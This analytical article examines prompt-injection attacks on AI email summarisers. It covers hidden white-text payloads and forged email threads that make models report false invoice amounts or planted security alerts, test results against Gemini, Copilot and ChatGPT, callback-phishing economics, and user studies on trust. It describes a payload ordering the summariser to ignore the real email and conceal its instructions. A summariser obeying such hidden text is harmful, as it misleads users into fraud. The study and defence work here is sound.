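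Gibney reported the count in August 2026 in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, a laboratory test for Forcepoint. Gibney built an Outlook add-in that sent an email's headers and body to a short program. The program joined them into one string and passed it to claude-haiku-4-5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with a two-sentence instruction to summarise the email. It then returned the model's answer to Outlook.

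Two emails, one clean and one injected, looked nearly identical in Outlook. The injected one had a hidden passage between two paragraphs, set in white type with the font size and line height at zero. The recipient could see only 537 of the 1,009 characters that the program sent to the model. The other 472 were the payload. Its only visible trace was some extra white space above the sign-off, which Gibney notes an attacker could easily remove.

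The payload supplied a different invoice amount and a different date. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the hidden text told the summariser to ignore the legitimate message, summarise the hidden version and mention neither the instructions nor the text they displaced. The last instruction is an attempt to keep the summary from exposing the attack. In one retest of the Gemini attack, the summary did expose it by mentioning a hidden warning.

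Gibney fixed the criteria for success before the runs and put each email through the summariser ten times.

| Detail in the summary | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| False amount, EUR 46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time, 3 September at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name of a person in the genuine email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

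The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the injected summaries mixed the two versions or mentioned the hidden notice, so a reader who saw only the summary had no reason to be suspicious. The injected runs were also generally faster, by roughly half a second to a second, probably because the model had less to write.

Ten successes in ten runs are too few to show that the attack always works. If each run had succeeded independently with a probability of 74%, ten successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The runs were also not very independent, because Gibney set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each token, to zero. At that setting the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so ten runs on the same email are close to ten copies of a single observation. They show that the result is stable for this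 email and this model. Finding out how many different emails would succeed would require varying the email.

The test also left out the defences a commercial product might have. The program didn't remove hidden text, mark the email as untrusted or check the finished summary, and its standing instruction didn't warn the model about orders inside emails. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system and says the attack was not against Outlook or any named summariser. The experiment therefore measures what one model does when nothing blocks hidden instructions. Gibney expects other models to behave similarly in an equally unprotected system, but tested only this one.

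Some companies probably run summarisers like this, since connecting a mailbox to a model takes only a few lines of code and the quickest version has no guardrails. The result matters in practice for those companies, but nobody has counted how many there are.

When someone pastes hidden text into Outlook's editor, the editor removes most of the styles that conceal it, so white text on a white background is the only way left to hide it. The styles stayed intact when a program sent the message, and Outlook did not remove them when it received and displayed the message. The editor's filtering is therefore no real obstacle to a phisher, who would normally send mail with a program.

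### Forged threads without commands

The August payload combined hidden text with direct orders to the AI, so its success could not show whether either would have been enough alone. Forcepoint separated the two in a follow-up published on 28 September. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes six test emails that presented forged content in plain view, below thirty blank lines, or hidden by styling, each with and without explicit orders to the AI. Forcepoint ran each email ten times, again at temperature zero and with no guardrails. The fullest press account of the results is *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), written for the Japanese site Security Measures Lab.

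The genuine part of the email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for EUR 8,650. Below it, the researchers added what looked like a second message in the same thread, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines. The forged message moved the review to 3 September and raised the invoice to EUR 46,200.

The false amount and date appeared in all 60 summaries. Headlines emphasized the absence of hidden text and commands, which was true of only two of the six emails: one with the text in plain view and one with blank lines. Even the plain-view version succeeded ten times out of ten.

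The orders did affect how much true information reached the summaries. According to 三村, all four genuine facts that Forcepoint had chosen in advance disappeared from the summaries of the three emails with orders. In the email that had only blank lines, half of the correct information went missing. So the forged message was enough to get the false figure into the summary, and an explicit order also removed the facts that might have contradicted it. When some of those facts survive, a careful reader has a chance to notice the inconsistency.

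Every version scored ten out of ten for the false details, so the experiment doesn't show which presentation works best. Testing a summariser with some defences would probably reveal differences. A filter that removes invisible text would stop the hidden versions, and one that looks for orders addressed to an AI would stop the versions with orders. The forged thread in plain view would pass both filters. According to 三村, Forcepoint's explanation is that the headers act as an instruction because they indicate to the model which message is newer.

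It is debatable whether this is still prompt injection, since the email contained no command. The model reported the latest figure in the thread, roughly as a human assistant would. Its mistake was to accept the forged message as genuine, but nothing in the text could have shown whether it was. Whoever sent the email could have typed the lines in its body that name a sender and date. A mail program can verify some things about the sender of the whole message, but a summariser that receives only the text has no such check on the messages quoted inside it.

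The forged thread has an advantage over hidden text when the victim checks the original email. In the August test, anyone who did so would have seen only the correct amount. In the plain-view version from September, they would have seen a forged message that matched the summary.

### From a false invoice to a false alert

Neither Forcepoint payload was written to produce a security warning, so the 100% rates are hard to apply here. A model might be less likely to reproduce a compromised-password notice with a phone number than an invoice figure, because the notice resembles the many scams in its training data. A planted alert also has to be added to the summary, while the August payload replaced the content outright. But both tasks depend on exact copying, and claude-haiku-4-5 reproduced the false amount, date and time in every injected run. A phone number is longer, but probably not by enough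 to cause serious difficulty.

An attacker could also put an alert in a forged thread, for example by adding a message that seems to come from the recipient's IT department, with a warning and a number to call. The summary would probably attribute the warning to IT, so it would no longer seem to come from the assistant itself, but it might still be persuasive enough. None of these researchers tested this.

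Published success rates range from almost nothing to 100%, depending on what each attacker asked for and what defences were in place. The generic overrides that Khodayari and colleagues collected from web pages had the lowest rates, and Verma and Yadav's purpose-written but harmless instructions did somewhat better. The August payload fitted the task closely and met no defence. A criminal who tailored a payload to one assistant would use wording closer to the August test's, but would face defences closer to those in Permiso's Copilot tests. In the Copilot tests, a longer email was enough to turn a refusal into occasional success, so little tailoring may be needed.

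Occasional success may be enough for a bulk sender, because sending another thousand emails costs little and a refusal doesn't hurt the attacker unless it leads someone to report the message. Whether the alert appears in nine summaries out of ten or only one matters far more in an attack on one particular person, and that rate is still missing for the commercial products.

The table sets these tests beside the Gemini demonstration. Only the Gemini alert used a phone number.

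| Tested by | Product and surface | Payload | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa, July 2025 | Gmail, Gemini summary button | Hidden order; alert with phone number | Alert below a normal summary; no rate given | None confirmed for this payload |
| Permiso, March 2026 | Copilot, Outlook button | Blunt order, then the same idea in a longer email | Refused the blunt version; the longer one gave normal summaries or fragments of planted text | Patch complete 11 March 2026 (CVE-2026-26133) |
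| Permiso, March 2026 | Copilot, Outlook side panel | Order in a longer email | Mostly ignored or refused; complied with some mail programs | Same patch |
| Permiso, March 2026 | Copilot in Teams | Order in a longer email | Normal summary followed by planted text; no rate given | Same patch |
| Permiso, May 2026 | ChatGPT, page summary from Firefox | Layout rule on a web page; alert with link or QR code | Fake account alert below a normal summary; no rate given | None apparent on 31 May 2026 |
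| Gibney, August 2026 | Test add-in for Outlook, no guardrails | Hidden order with false amount and date | False details in 10 of 10 summaries | Not applicable |
| Forcepoint, September 2026, as 三村 reports | Test summariser, no guardrails | Forged thread in six versions, three without orders | False details in 60 of 60 summaries | Not applicable |

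## Why plant a phone number instead of a link?

Criminals were sending emails with phone numbers instead of links years before the Gemini demonstration, even though a link seems easier because it takes one click and leads to a page that can collect passwords at any hour without staff. Security companies call the phone-number method callback phishing, or telephone-oriented attack delivery (TOAD). The message gets the victim to phone the attacker, and the fraud takes place during the call.

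### BazaCall

In July 2021 Microsoft described the BazaCall campaigns, a series of these frauds, from the first email to the ransom. The emails said that a free trial, of a photo editor or a recipe site for example, was about to end and that the company would soon charge the recipient's card for a paid subscription. They had no link or attachment, only a phone number to call with questions.

Callers reached a human agent in a fraudulent call centre, who offered to cancel the subscription and sent them to a website to download an Excel document containing a macro (a small program). The agent then told them which button to click to let the macro run. This installed BazaLoader, malware that gave the attackers control of the computer. The attackers then explored the company's network, copied its data and, in some cases, released ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. All of this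 could happen within 48 hours.

BazaCall still used a link and a malicious file, but victims encountered them during the phone call. Some users saw a warning about the download and deliberately bypassed it. Microsoft thinks the call agents probably told them to, threatening that the charge would otherwise go through. A download from an ordinary phishing email can trigger the same warning, but there is no agent on the phone to persuade the user to ignore it.

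Each BazaCall email also had a unique code that looked like an account number and let the attackers recognise the recipient and track responses. The reference code in the Gemini alert could serve the same purpose. An attacker who put a different code in each email would learn from the callers which emails had produced an alert, and so which wording worked. Without such codes, the attacker has no easy way to see what an assistant did with a payload in someone else's inbox.

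### From false invoices to false IT support

A later group, known as the Silent Ransom Group or Luna Moth, worked without the malware. Security Affairs' *Silent Ransom Group targeting law firms, the FBI warns* links it to the BazaCall campaigns. According to the FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Targeting Law Firms* (2025), the group has operated since 2022 and became known for emails that imitated companies with subscription plans. The emails claimed only a small fee because that is less likely to raise immediate suspicion.

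When the victim called to cancel, the group emailed a link to remote-access software, which IT departments use to fix computers from a distance. Antivirus products are unlikely to flag these tools because they are legitimate. The group used them to find and copy valuable files, then threatened to sell or publish them unless the victim paid. Since spring 2023, the group has mostly attacked American law firms.

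In March 2025, the FBI saw the group switch to phoning employees and posing as their company's IT department. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the group was also sending emails that urged employees to call the supposed IT department. If the remote session failed, the group sent someone to the office to plug a storage device into the computer. The visitor claimed that the computer needed a backup because the phishing email might have done damage.

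The new story resembles that of a planted alert, in which the recipient learns of a security problem and gets a number to call for help. The FBI described the direct calls as "highly effective" but gave no success rate and did not compare them with the invoices.

An alert about a stolen password also makes it easy for the scammer on the phone to ask for the old password, because confirming it sounds like part of fixing the problem. Criminals can already buy tools for this kind of call. In April 2026, the email security company Abnormal AI described a kit called ATHR, which has fake login pages for Google, Microsoft and several other companies. The kit passes the details victims enter to whoever is handling the call.

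### How common is it?

The best recent figures on losses come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles reports from the public to the Internet Crime Complaint Center. It lists 47,794 complaints of tech and customer support fraud, with losses of $2.13 billion. Complaints rose by a third from 36,002 the year before, and losses rose by nearly half from $1.46 billion. The FBI groups this category with government impersonation as call centre fraud, which totals more than 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses.

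These totals are a poor measure of callback phishing. The support category covers anyone who poses as technical or customer support, however the contact began, so it includes cases where the fraudster called first. It may also miss some callback cases, because each complaint gets only one crime type. If a callback email led to stolen files and a ransom demand, the FBI might count it as extortion. Many victims also never complain to the FBI.

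The average loss was about $44,700 per support-scam complaint, against about $1,100 per phishing complaint. The telephone doesn't account for all of that difference. People probably report many phishing emails that cost them nothing, and some successful phishing will be recorded under the crime that followed it.

None of these figures is specific to AI summaries. The FBI marks some complaints as AI-related, including 574 support complaints with losses of $19.5 million, but that only means the complaints mention AI. The report's examples of AI in fraud include cloned voices, fake profiles and machine-written messages. Someone who called a number in an email summary might not think to mention the summary.

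There is also some overlap between the people who lose money in these calls and the people who read AI summaries. Complainants who gave an age under 60 accounted for only a third of the support losses, and the rest came from people who were 60 or over or gave no age. Summaries probably reached few retired people when they were mainly a feature of paid work accounts, but Gmail has since brought them to free accounts.

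Email security companies measure messages rather than losses. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, has begun collecting the phone numbers in scam emails. Between 26 February and 31 March 2026, it found 1,652 different numbers in emails that imitated PayPal, Norton LifeLock, McAfee or Geek Squad, an American computer repair service. One number appeared in 117 emails in a single day. The count doesn't measure how many people called, and it leaves out scams that used other companies' names.

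Some of the emails are genuine apart from the number. *Parasitizing trust* (Brown, 2026) describes about 1,400 order notices sent by the real systems of Staples and Dell, for goods such as an iPad. Attackers had put the word "helpline" and a phone number where the shipping or billing details should have been. The notices passed the standard checks that an email comes from the domain it names, but those checks don't verify that a phone number in the message belongs to the same company.

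### What the attacker gains

A phone number is harder for software to check than a link. Software can compare a link's address with a list of known phishing sites, open the page, or rewrite the link so that another check runs when someone clicks. If the page is malicious, a company can block it for all its staff. Few filters, if any, would call a phone number to find out who answers. Microsoft found that BazaCall emails were harder for traditional filters to detect because they had no links or attachments.

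Filters can use lists of bad phone numbers, but Cisco Talos reports that information about numbers spreads more slowly than information about web addresses and malicious files. One reason, according to another Talos post, is that email security companies and the services that rate phone numbers mostly don't share the numbers they see with each other. A number may therefore go unflagged for several days.

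The attacker gains a second advantage when the victim dials, because the call doesn't go through the company's mail system and an employee may well make it on their own phone. Phone companies have defences against scam calls, but Stark (2026) points out in *Scammers are now having you call them* that these may not work when the victim places the call.

A phone number also connects the victim to a live scammer, who can hear hesitation and answer the particular doubt, whereas a phishing page shows every visitor the same text. In TechRadar's *Scammers are once again abusing PDFs to trick victims*, Talos researchers say that people tend to regard the phone as a safe way to deal with an organisation, and that live conversation lets an attacker work on their emotions. The FBI's figures include an extreme case that a web page alone would probably rarely produce. In about 725 complaints, couriers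 collected cash or gold from the victims, many of them after support or government impersonation scams, and the losses averaged about $430,000.

In a planted alert, a number has the further advantage that it still works when the summary feature removes or disables links.

### What it costs

A phone scam needs people to answer the calls, so the scammers have to pay staff and run a call centre that police can raid. In December 2025, Indian investigators working with the FBI broke up a network in Noida, near Delhi, and arrested six people. The network had defrauded more than 600 Americans, who reported losses of more than $48.7 million. The FBI counted about 175 arrests from 13 joint operations in India that year.

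AI may reduce what scammers spend on callers. The ATHR kit costs $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits, and its AI voice agent follows a ten-part script, so one operator can run a campaign without trained callers. This description comes from Abnormal AI, which sells protection against such attacks, and it is better evidence of what criminals can buy than of how well the voice agent persuades people.

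Attackers also need a supply of numbers. Most use internet telephony, which is cheap and lets them order numbers automatically. They often buy a run of consecutive numbers and switch to the next when a phone company blocks one. Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms fraud, describes resellers who charge illegal call centres a premium because they ask for no identification.

Talos tracked 1,652 numbers, and most appeared on only one day. The other 108 (6.5%) were usually active for two to six days. (Talos also gives a median lifespan of about 14 days, which is hard to reconcile with either duration.) A number may keep working after the last email that contains it, but the attacker can't replace it in emails already sent. This is a particular problem for a planted alert, because the recipient may not ask for a summary until days later, after the number has stopped working.

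The last drawback is that the victim has to do more. Clicking a link takes a second and hardly feels like a decision, while phoning a stranger takes several minutes, and some people will avoid it if they can. But anyone who does call has already accepted much of the story, so the agents spend less time on people who were never going to fall for it.

### From delivery to loss

An ordinary callback email and a planted alert both have to reach the target, be noticed and be believed before the target calls the number and suffers a loss. They differ mainly in the first three steps.

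The visible text of an email with a planted alert can be about anything and needn't mention money, but a filter that reads the email's code can still find the hidden number and the styling that hides it. Honest senders have little reason to use such styling on a phone number. Ordinary callback emails can avoid text filters by putting the number in an image or a PDF, and Talos has seen the same number in several attachment formats. A planted alert can't use this trick if the summary feature reads only the body of the email.

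Attackers could also exploit the reputation of a trusted sender. Figueroa warns that newsletters, customer databases and automated ticket systems could carry payloads, so one hijacked account might reach thousands of inboxes. Criminals have already inserted their own text into genuine automated notices from Staples and Dell. However, a shipping field may not accept the styling that hides text, and it may be too short for a payload.

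An ordinary email shows the phone number to far more people than a planted alert does, because anyone who opens the email sees the number. The planted alert reaches only people who read a summary, and only when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

A planted alert should be easier to believe than an ordinary scam email. The ordinary email gives the reader visible reasons to doubt it, such as an unknown sender and a purchase they never made, while the email behind a planted alert can look harmless.

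The phone number may still look odd. The owner of a personal account would have to believe that Google runs a helpline for personal users and advertises it at the bottom of an email summary. People who have tried to reach someone at a large technology company may find the helpline the least believable part of the Gemini alert. Employees are more used to phoning for help with an account, but they usually call their own company's helpdesk, and some will know its number. An attacker might do better to pose as IT support, as the Silent Ransom Group now does, than as Google, though employees could still check the number against the staff directory.

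Once the victim dials, a planted alert works much like a false invoice. The scammer may have a slightly harder job with a planted alert if the caller rereads the email during the call, because it contains no warning, whereas a false invoice is still there to see.

### An example with invented numbers

Whether the extra steps are worthwhile depends on the rate at each stage. The percentages below are invented to show how the stages combine. An attacker sends 100,000 emails of each kind.

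| Stage | Ordinary callback email | People left | Planted alert | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reaches the inbox | 30% | 30,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Recipient reads the email (ordinary) or its summary (planted) | 50% | 15,000 | 10% | 6,000 |
| Model includes the alert | no such step | 15,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| Recipient believes it | 2% | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| Recipient calls | 25% | 75 | 25% | 60 |
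| Caller loses money | 20% | 15 | 20% | 12 |

The planted alert does slightly worse here, even though its emails arrive twice as often and its readers are ten times as likely to believe it. Too many recipients are lost in the two steps between the email arriving and the reader seeing the alert.

Since the rates for the last two stages are the same, they drop out of the comparison. The planted alert wins if the share of recipients who read a summary, multiplied by the share of summaries that include the alert, is more than

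(30% ÷ 60%) × 50% × (2% ÷ 20%) = 2.5%.

In the table, 10% of recipients read a summary and the model includes the alert 20% of the time, so 2% of recipients see the alert in a summary. If summaries became automatic and 40% of recipients read one, that share would rise to 8%, and the planted alert would result in 48 victims, compared with 15 for the ordinary email. If the company then trained its model to include the alert only 1% of the time, the share would fall to 0.4% and the number of victims to two or three.

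The result is just as sensitive to the delivery rate, which I set in the attacker's favour. If filters detected the hidden text and stopped as many of these emails as ordinary ones, the threshold would double to 5%. The planted alert would then lead to six victims if users had to request summaries, or 24 if summaries were automatic.

The table doesn't show how long the phone number lasts before someone blocks it. The planted number might last longer, because only 960 people see the alert and reject it, while 14,700 people read the ordinary campaign's email and don't believe it, and any of them can report it. The table also assumes that the attacker can answer every call. With automatic summaries there would be 240 calls instead of 75, and a small call centre might miss many of them.

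An attacker who wants to target a particular law firm can avoid these losses by phoning its staff directly, as the Silent Ransom Group does. Direct calls take more work per target, but they don't depend on an email getting through, a model following the planted instructions, or a victim deciding to call.

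## Why might a warning in the assistant's voice persuade more?

A planted alert reaches fewer people than an ordinary scam email, so it has to convince a larger share of them to be worth the attacker's trouble. The researchers who demonstrated the attack expect that it would. Figueroa writes that the warning looks as if it came from Google itself. Permiso writes that readers are sceptical of a suspicious message at the bottom of an email, but less so when the same message appears in Copilot's summary panel. Permiso calls this trust transfer, meaning that the reader gives the attacker's words the credibility of the assistant that repeats them.

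Neither source tested on users whether a warning in the assistant's voice persuades more, and the claim combines several ideas that could each be right or wrong. In a summary, the warning seems to come from the mail provider instead of a stranger, and it appears without the sender's address, the odd layout and other signs of fraud. The reader usually asked for the summary, and the sentences before the warning are true. The same product also displays real security notices. Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not summaries.

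### The missing sender

People use the sender to judge an email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 phishing emails written by a language model. The more credible the sender seemed, the less suspicious they found the email, with a correlation of −0.44 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Personal details were associated with lower suspicion to a similar degree.

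The emails that participants suspected most included scareware, which frightens the reader with a false threat, such as a fake warning about a stolen password. The researchers note that unfamiliar senders are more plausible in these kinds of email, so ratings of whole emails can't show whether participants were reacting to the sender or to the frightening message. If they were reacting to the sender, a summary would remove that reason for suspicion because the alert has no sender of its own, whereas if they were reacting to the message, they would still be suspicious of it in a summary.

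Some signs of fraud survive summarising better than others. Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, list the clues in a fake Netflix email: a generic greeting, urgent language, a request to verify the account, and a link that doesn't match the company's domain. A summary has no greeting, and an alert with a phone number has no link to inspect. The urgency and the request about an account remain, and the sender's address is usually still visible because the email is on the same screen as its summary. But a reader who thinks Google wrote the warning has no reason to check who sent the email.

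A warning that seems to come from a large company instead of a stranger should help the attacker only if people respond to authority, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one on 2,624 students at an American university. Researchers sent them 64 versions of an email that led to a fake university portal, using different combinations of six influence techniques. Appeals to authority significantly reduced the number of students who complied.

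That experiment is better evidence than a questionnaire because it measured what people did. Its result is a good reason to doubt that official-sounding wording helps much by itself. However, the students were reading an email whose author claimed authority, and they could weigh that claim against the rest of the message. A planted alert gets its authority from its position on the screen. If a planted alert does persuade more people than the same words in an email, the placement probably matters more than the capital letters.

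The review also describes a mock phishing experiment on 474 students, in which pleasant messages that left some uncertainty could make people more susceptible. A flat statement that someone has stolen your password is neither pleasant nor uncertain. Fake security alerts may therefore be less persuasive in general, but this would apply to an alert in an email as much as to one in a summary.

### Trusting work one has delegated

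*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that people wonder whether a stranger's email is safe, but once they have given a job to an assistant, they think about whether the job is done. The paper then tests how often people notice that an attacker has tampered with their assistant.

The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, such as writing a cover letter, choosing between job candidates or answering email. An AI agent helped with each task, and the researchers set up an attack on every agent. Participants also saw one of three safety notices: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or a pop-up that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

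With the disclaimer, 8.6% noticed something, including those who were unsure, and 2.7% could describe the attack. The share who noticed something was 20% with the reminder and 25% with the pop-up. These figures probably count tasks rather than people, because elsewhere the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The three group sizes are also inconsistent, at roughly 100 each in the description of the design but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The low overall rate is therefore more reliable than the differences between the notices.

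The cover letter task comes closest to a planted alert. The researchers put white text in the code of a job advertisement, telling the agent to spell "University" as "Universität". The participants' task was to produce a good letter, and the German word appeared in it. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, 6.3% noticed anything odd.

The email task is no more relevant, despite how it sounds. In it, a malicious email made the agent send private information to the attacker and then delete the evidence. About 9% of participants noticed something, but they had less to see.

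The experiment's attacks succeeded when nobody noticed them, whereas a planted alert works only if the reader notices it, believes it and calls the number, so the results don't show that over 90% of people would fall for one. Li and colleagues attribute the low detection rates mainly to participants' absorption in their task, which left little attention for security. Because of the same absorption, only 24% noticed the researchers' own disclaimer. Inattention therefore makes a reader less likely to question a planted alert, but also less likely to read it. For example, someone who opens a summary to find out when a meeting starts may stop reading once they have the time, and never reach a warning at the end.

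The participants also differed from the usual victims of support scams. Seventy per cent were under 35, and almost all used AI agents at least occasionally. Participants aged 35 and over noticed attacks less often than younger ones (5.5% against 9.4%), which suggests that older users may be at greater risk, though only 20 participants were 55 or older.

The argument from delegation applies best when the user clicks a button to request a summary. When Gmail displays one automatically, the reader hasn't delegated anything. They may still trust the summary, but as part of the product, like the folder list, rather than as an answer to their request.

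### True sentences before the false one

A planted alert usually comes after an accurate summary. Some participants in *Are You Sure?* said they had checked an agent's first few results and trusted the rest once they saw that those were right. Similarly, a reader who checks the start of a summary against the email would find that it matches and might stop checking.

In an experiment reported in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people set up a work laptop with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

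Nobody in the experiment received bad advice first, so it doesn't show whether the good advice made people more trusting. The researchers also told participants to base their settings on the chatbot's recommendations and cut off their internet access. With 15 people and those instructions, the exact proportion who complied means little.

Many participants sensed something was wrong. They trusted the good chatbot in 34 of the 42 reported ratings, but the bad one in only 11 of 28. Four people gave the bad chatbot very low ratings and completed the task anyway. One had no experience with firewalls and followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness".

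This matters for callback phishing because the attacker only needs the victim to call, not to be convinced. Someone who only half believes their password has leaked might call the number to check and end up talking to a professional fraudster. An experiment that measured only trust would miss these people.

### How people respond to false alarms

Mail programs already put warnings on suspicious messages, so a security notice in Gmail or Outlook looks normal. *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how people treat such a notice when it is wrong.

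The 750 participants thought they were testing a new email program. Each had an inbox of 14 emails, two of them phishing. When they clicked a phishing link, they saw a warning that an AI system had judged the link dangerous, with an explanation of why. The researchers tested whether explanations written by language models protect people as well as those written by experts. They found no significant difference between the experts' explanations and those written by Claude, Anthropic's model. They also attached a warning to a link in one genuine email, to see what people would do when the system made a mistake.

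People heeded this false alarm roughly as often as the true warnings. About 10 to 14% clicked past it, depending on the explanation, compared with about 7 to 15% for warnings about real phishing links.

But they could heed the warning easily and had nothing to lose by it. It had a prominent button that led back to the email, and the link belonged to a fictional office worker whose affairs didn't matter to them. To follow a planted alert, the reader has to phone a stranger, which is much more trouble. The warning in the experiment also blocked the screen, while a planted alert is a line of text that the reader can skip. Cau and colleagues note that people often overlook the passive banners above emails in programs such as Gmail. Since every warning in the experiment had the same structure, the results can't show whether attributing a warning to AI made any difference.

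Resembling a real notice may even make a fake warning less effective. In several of the experiment's conditions, people who found the warning more familiar were more likely to click past it, with each extra point on a five-point familiarity scale multiplying the odds by between 1.8 and 3.2. People who see many warnings learn to ignore them, so they might also ignore a fake one that copies the usual style.

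Li and colleagues found, by contrast, that participants who saw the reminders or pop-ups but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Several took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. A planted alert could increase trust in the same way, because it looks like something a carefully designed product would show.

The strongest evidence against the idea that AI alarms are persuasive comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono falsified a few verdicts to test whether the analysts would follow them.

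| False verdict | Analysts who made the same mistake, AI verdict visible | Analysts who made the same mistake, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |

The false alarms made a difference of only six points, which was not statistically significant. The false reassurance nearly tripled the number of missed attacks. If ordinary readers respond the same way, an attacker might do better with a summary that makes a fraudulent email look safe, as Melo's false sender details could.

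This trial supports only a tentative conclusion. Bono told the analysts that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts 95% of the time, so they had good reason to doubt an alarm more than an all-clear. Each analyst also saw only one false alarm. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% range for the true difference of about −13 to +25 points, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The analysts were also professionals who could see the email's code and were offered a bonus for accuracy.

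Members of the public may be easier to mislead. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 489 people, who judged emails using generic advice, accurate advice about the specific email, or realistic advice with some errors. Specific advice worked better than generic advice, but the errors could reduce people's accuracy.

Morales Flores and colleagues had 140 people judge four emails using a chatbot built into a copy of Gmail's interface, while another 155 worked without the chatbot. One of the emails was a genuine message from Amazon that the chatbot's underlying model mistook for phishing. The researchers report that people relied on the chatbot even when they were confident in their own ability to spot spam, and that it may not have improved the judgement of confident and knowledgeable users. They also suggest that earlier education about spam had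 helped participants. These findings are the closest thing to support for Permiso's point about training, since people seem to have learned something useful about emails but may set it aside when an assistant is available to judge for them.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same warning in both an email and its summary, so the claim that the summary version is more persuasive is an inference, though it sounds reasonable.

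An experiment on search engines comes closer than most to testing this. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with seeing no summary, reading one moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Their intentions to act moved less. The effects were often larger among people who trusted AI more.

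The comparison group saw no summary, so the experiment measured the combined effect of an extra argument and its AI label. The same sentences in an ordinary search result might have changed people's opinions just as much. Forming an opinion about a health issue is also very different from deciding to phone a helpline.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea of trust transfer. It examined AI systems that defended wrong answers with convincing explanations, and participants reported what they based their trust on. The plausibility of the explanation mattered most. People who based their trust on the AI itself reported low trust, whether the explanation was right or wrong.

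If the same holds for planted alerts, they would persuade mostly through their wording, which an attacker can also use in an email. But an alert's plausibility depends partly on where it appears. Readers would expect Google, but not an unknown supplier, to know that their password has leaked. The alert could therefore be more believable in Google's summary than in the supplier's email, even to a reader with no special faith in AI.

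*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested manipulative tactics in conversations with an AI. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to comply and less aware of the manipulation. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.22, so differences in trust accounted for only about 5% of the variation in compliance. The analysis was exploratory and covered about 150 people.

On this evidence, missing cues about the sender are a better explanation than trust in the assistant. Studies repeatedly find that people judge emails by their apparent source, and a summary separates the warning from that source. The evidence that people believe a statement because an AI made it is weaker and less consistent.

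A fairly simple experiment could test both explanations. Researchers would show everyone the same warning and phone number. One group would see it in the body of an email, another in a summary as the assistant's own statement, and a third in a summary as the sender's claim ("The email says that your password has leaked"). Comparing how many people call in the first two groups would show how much the summary adds. Comparing the two summary groups would show how much the apparent author matters. The results would also help to interpret Breen's retest of the Gemini attack, in which the summary mentioned that the warning came from the email.

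### Reasons to doubt the alert

Many people have seen an AI system make a mistake. In *Are You Sure?*, the 193 participants who reported earlier problems with AI trusted it less than the others (3.65 versus 4.30 on a five-point scale) and said they checked its work more often. These participants also noticed more of the attacks. A reader like this might mistake a planted alert for another AI error and dismiss it, which would protect them as well as recognizing the attack would.

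The alert may also have nothing to do with the email, as when a summary of a delivery schedule ends with a warning about a Gmail password. Li and colleagues found that participants noticed something wrong in 24% of cases when they rated the agent's output as inconsistent with their expectations, and in 7% when they rated it as consistent. This is partly circular, since calling the output inconsistent is close to saying something is wrong with it. Still, an abrupt change of subject is a clue, and an attacker could remove it by making the visible email about account maintenance or a new security policy.

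Readers are more likely to distrust a fake helpline number if they know enough to find it implausible. In the chatbot experiment, five of the six people who received bad advice about screen locks distrusted it, because they knew that an unattended laptop should lock itself. Four of the six who were told to run several antivirus programs at once trusted the advice, which sounded like extra protection. A reader who knows that Google doesn't offer a helpline through email summaries is like the first group, while an employee who has never needed the IT department may be closer to the second.

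Finally, the reader can check the original email, which is usually just below the summary and, if short, very easy to reread. Ease of checking made a large difference in the agent experiment. In the cover letter task, where participants only had to look at the letter, 40% noticed something with the pop-up, compared with 6.3% with the disclaimer. In the email task, which was harder to check, only 15% noticed something with the pop-up, compared with 9.3% with the disclaimer.

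Checking a planted alert against the original email can backfire. If the payload is hidden, the reader will find an ordinary email with no warning in it. Someone who has never heard of hidden text may conclude that the mail provider wrote the warning, since the sender's email doesn't contain it. They would then be more convinced than a reader who never checked. A reader who knows about prompt injection would instead distrust the warning, because a summary shouldn't contain anything that isn't in the email.

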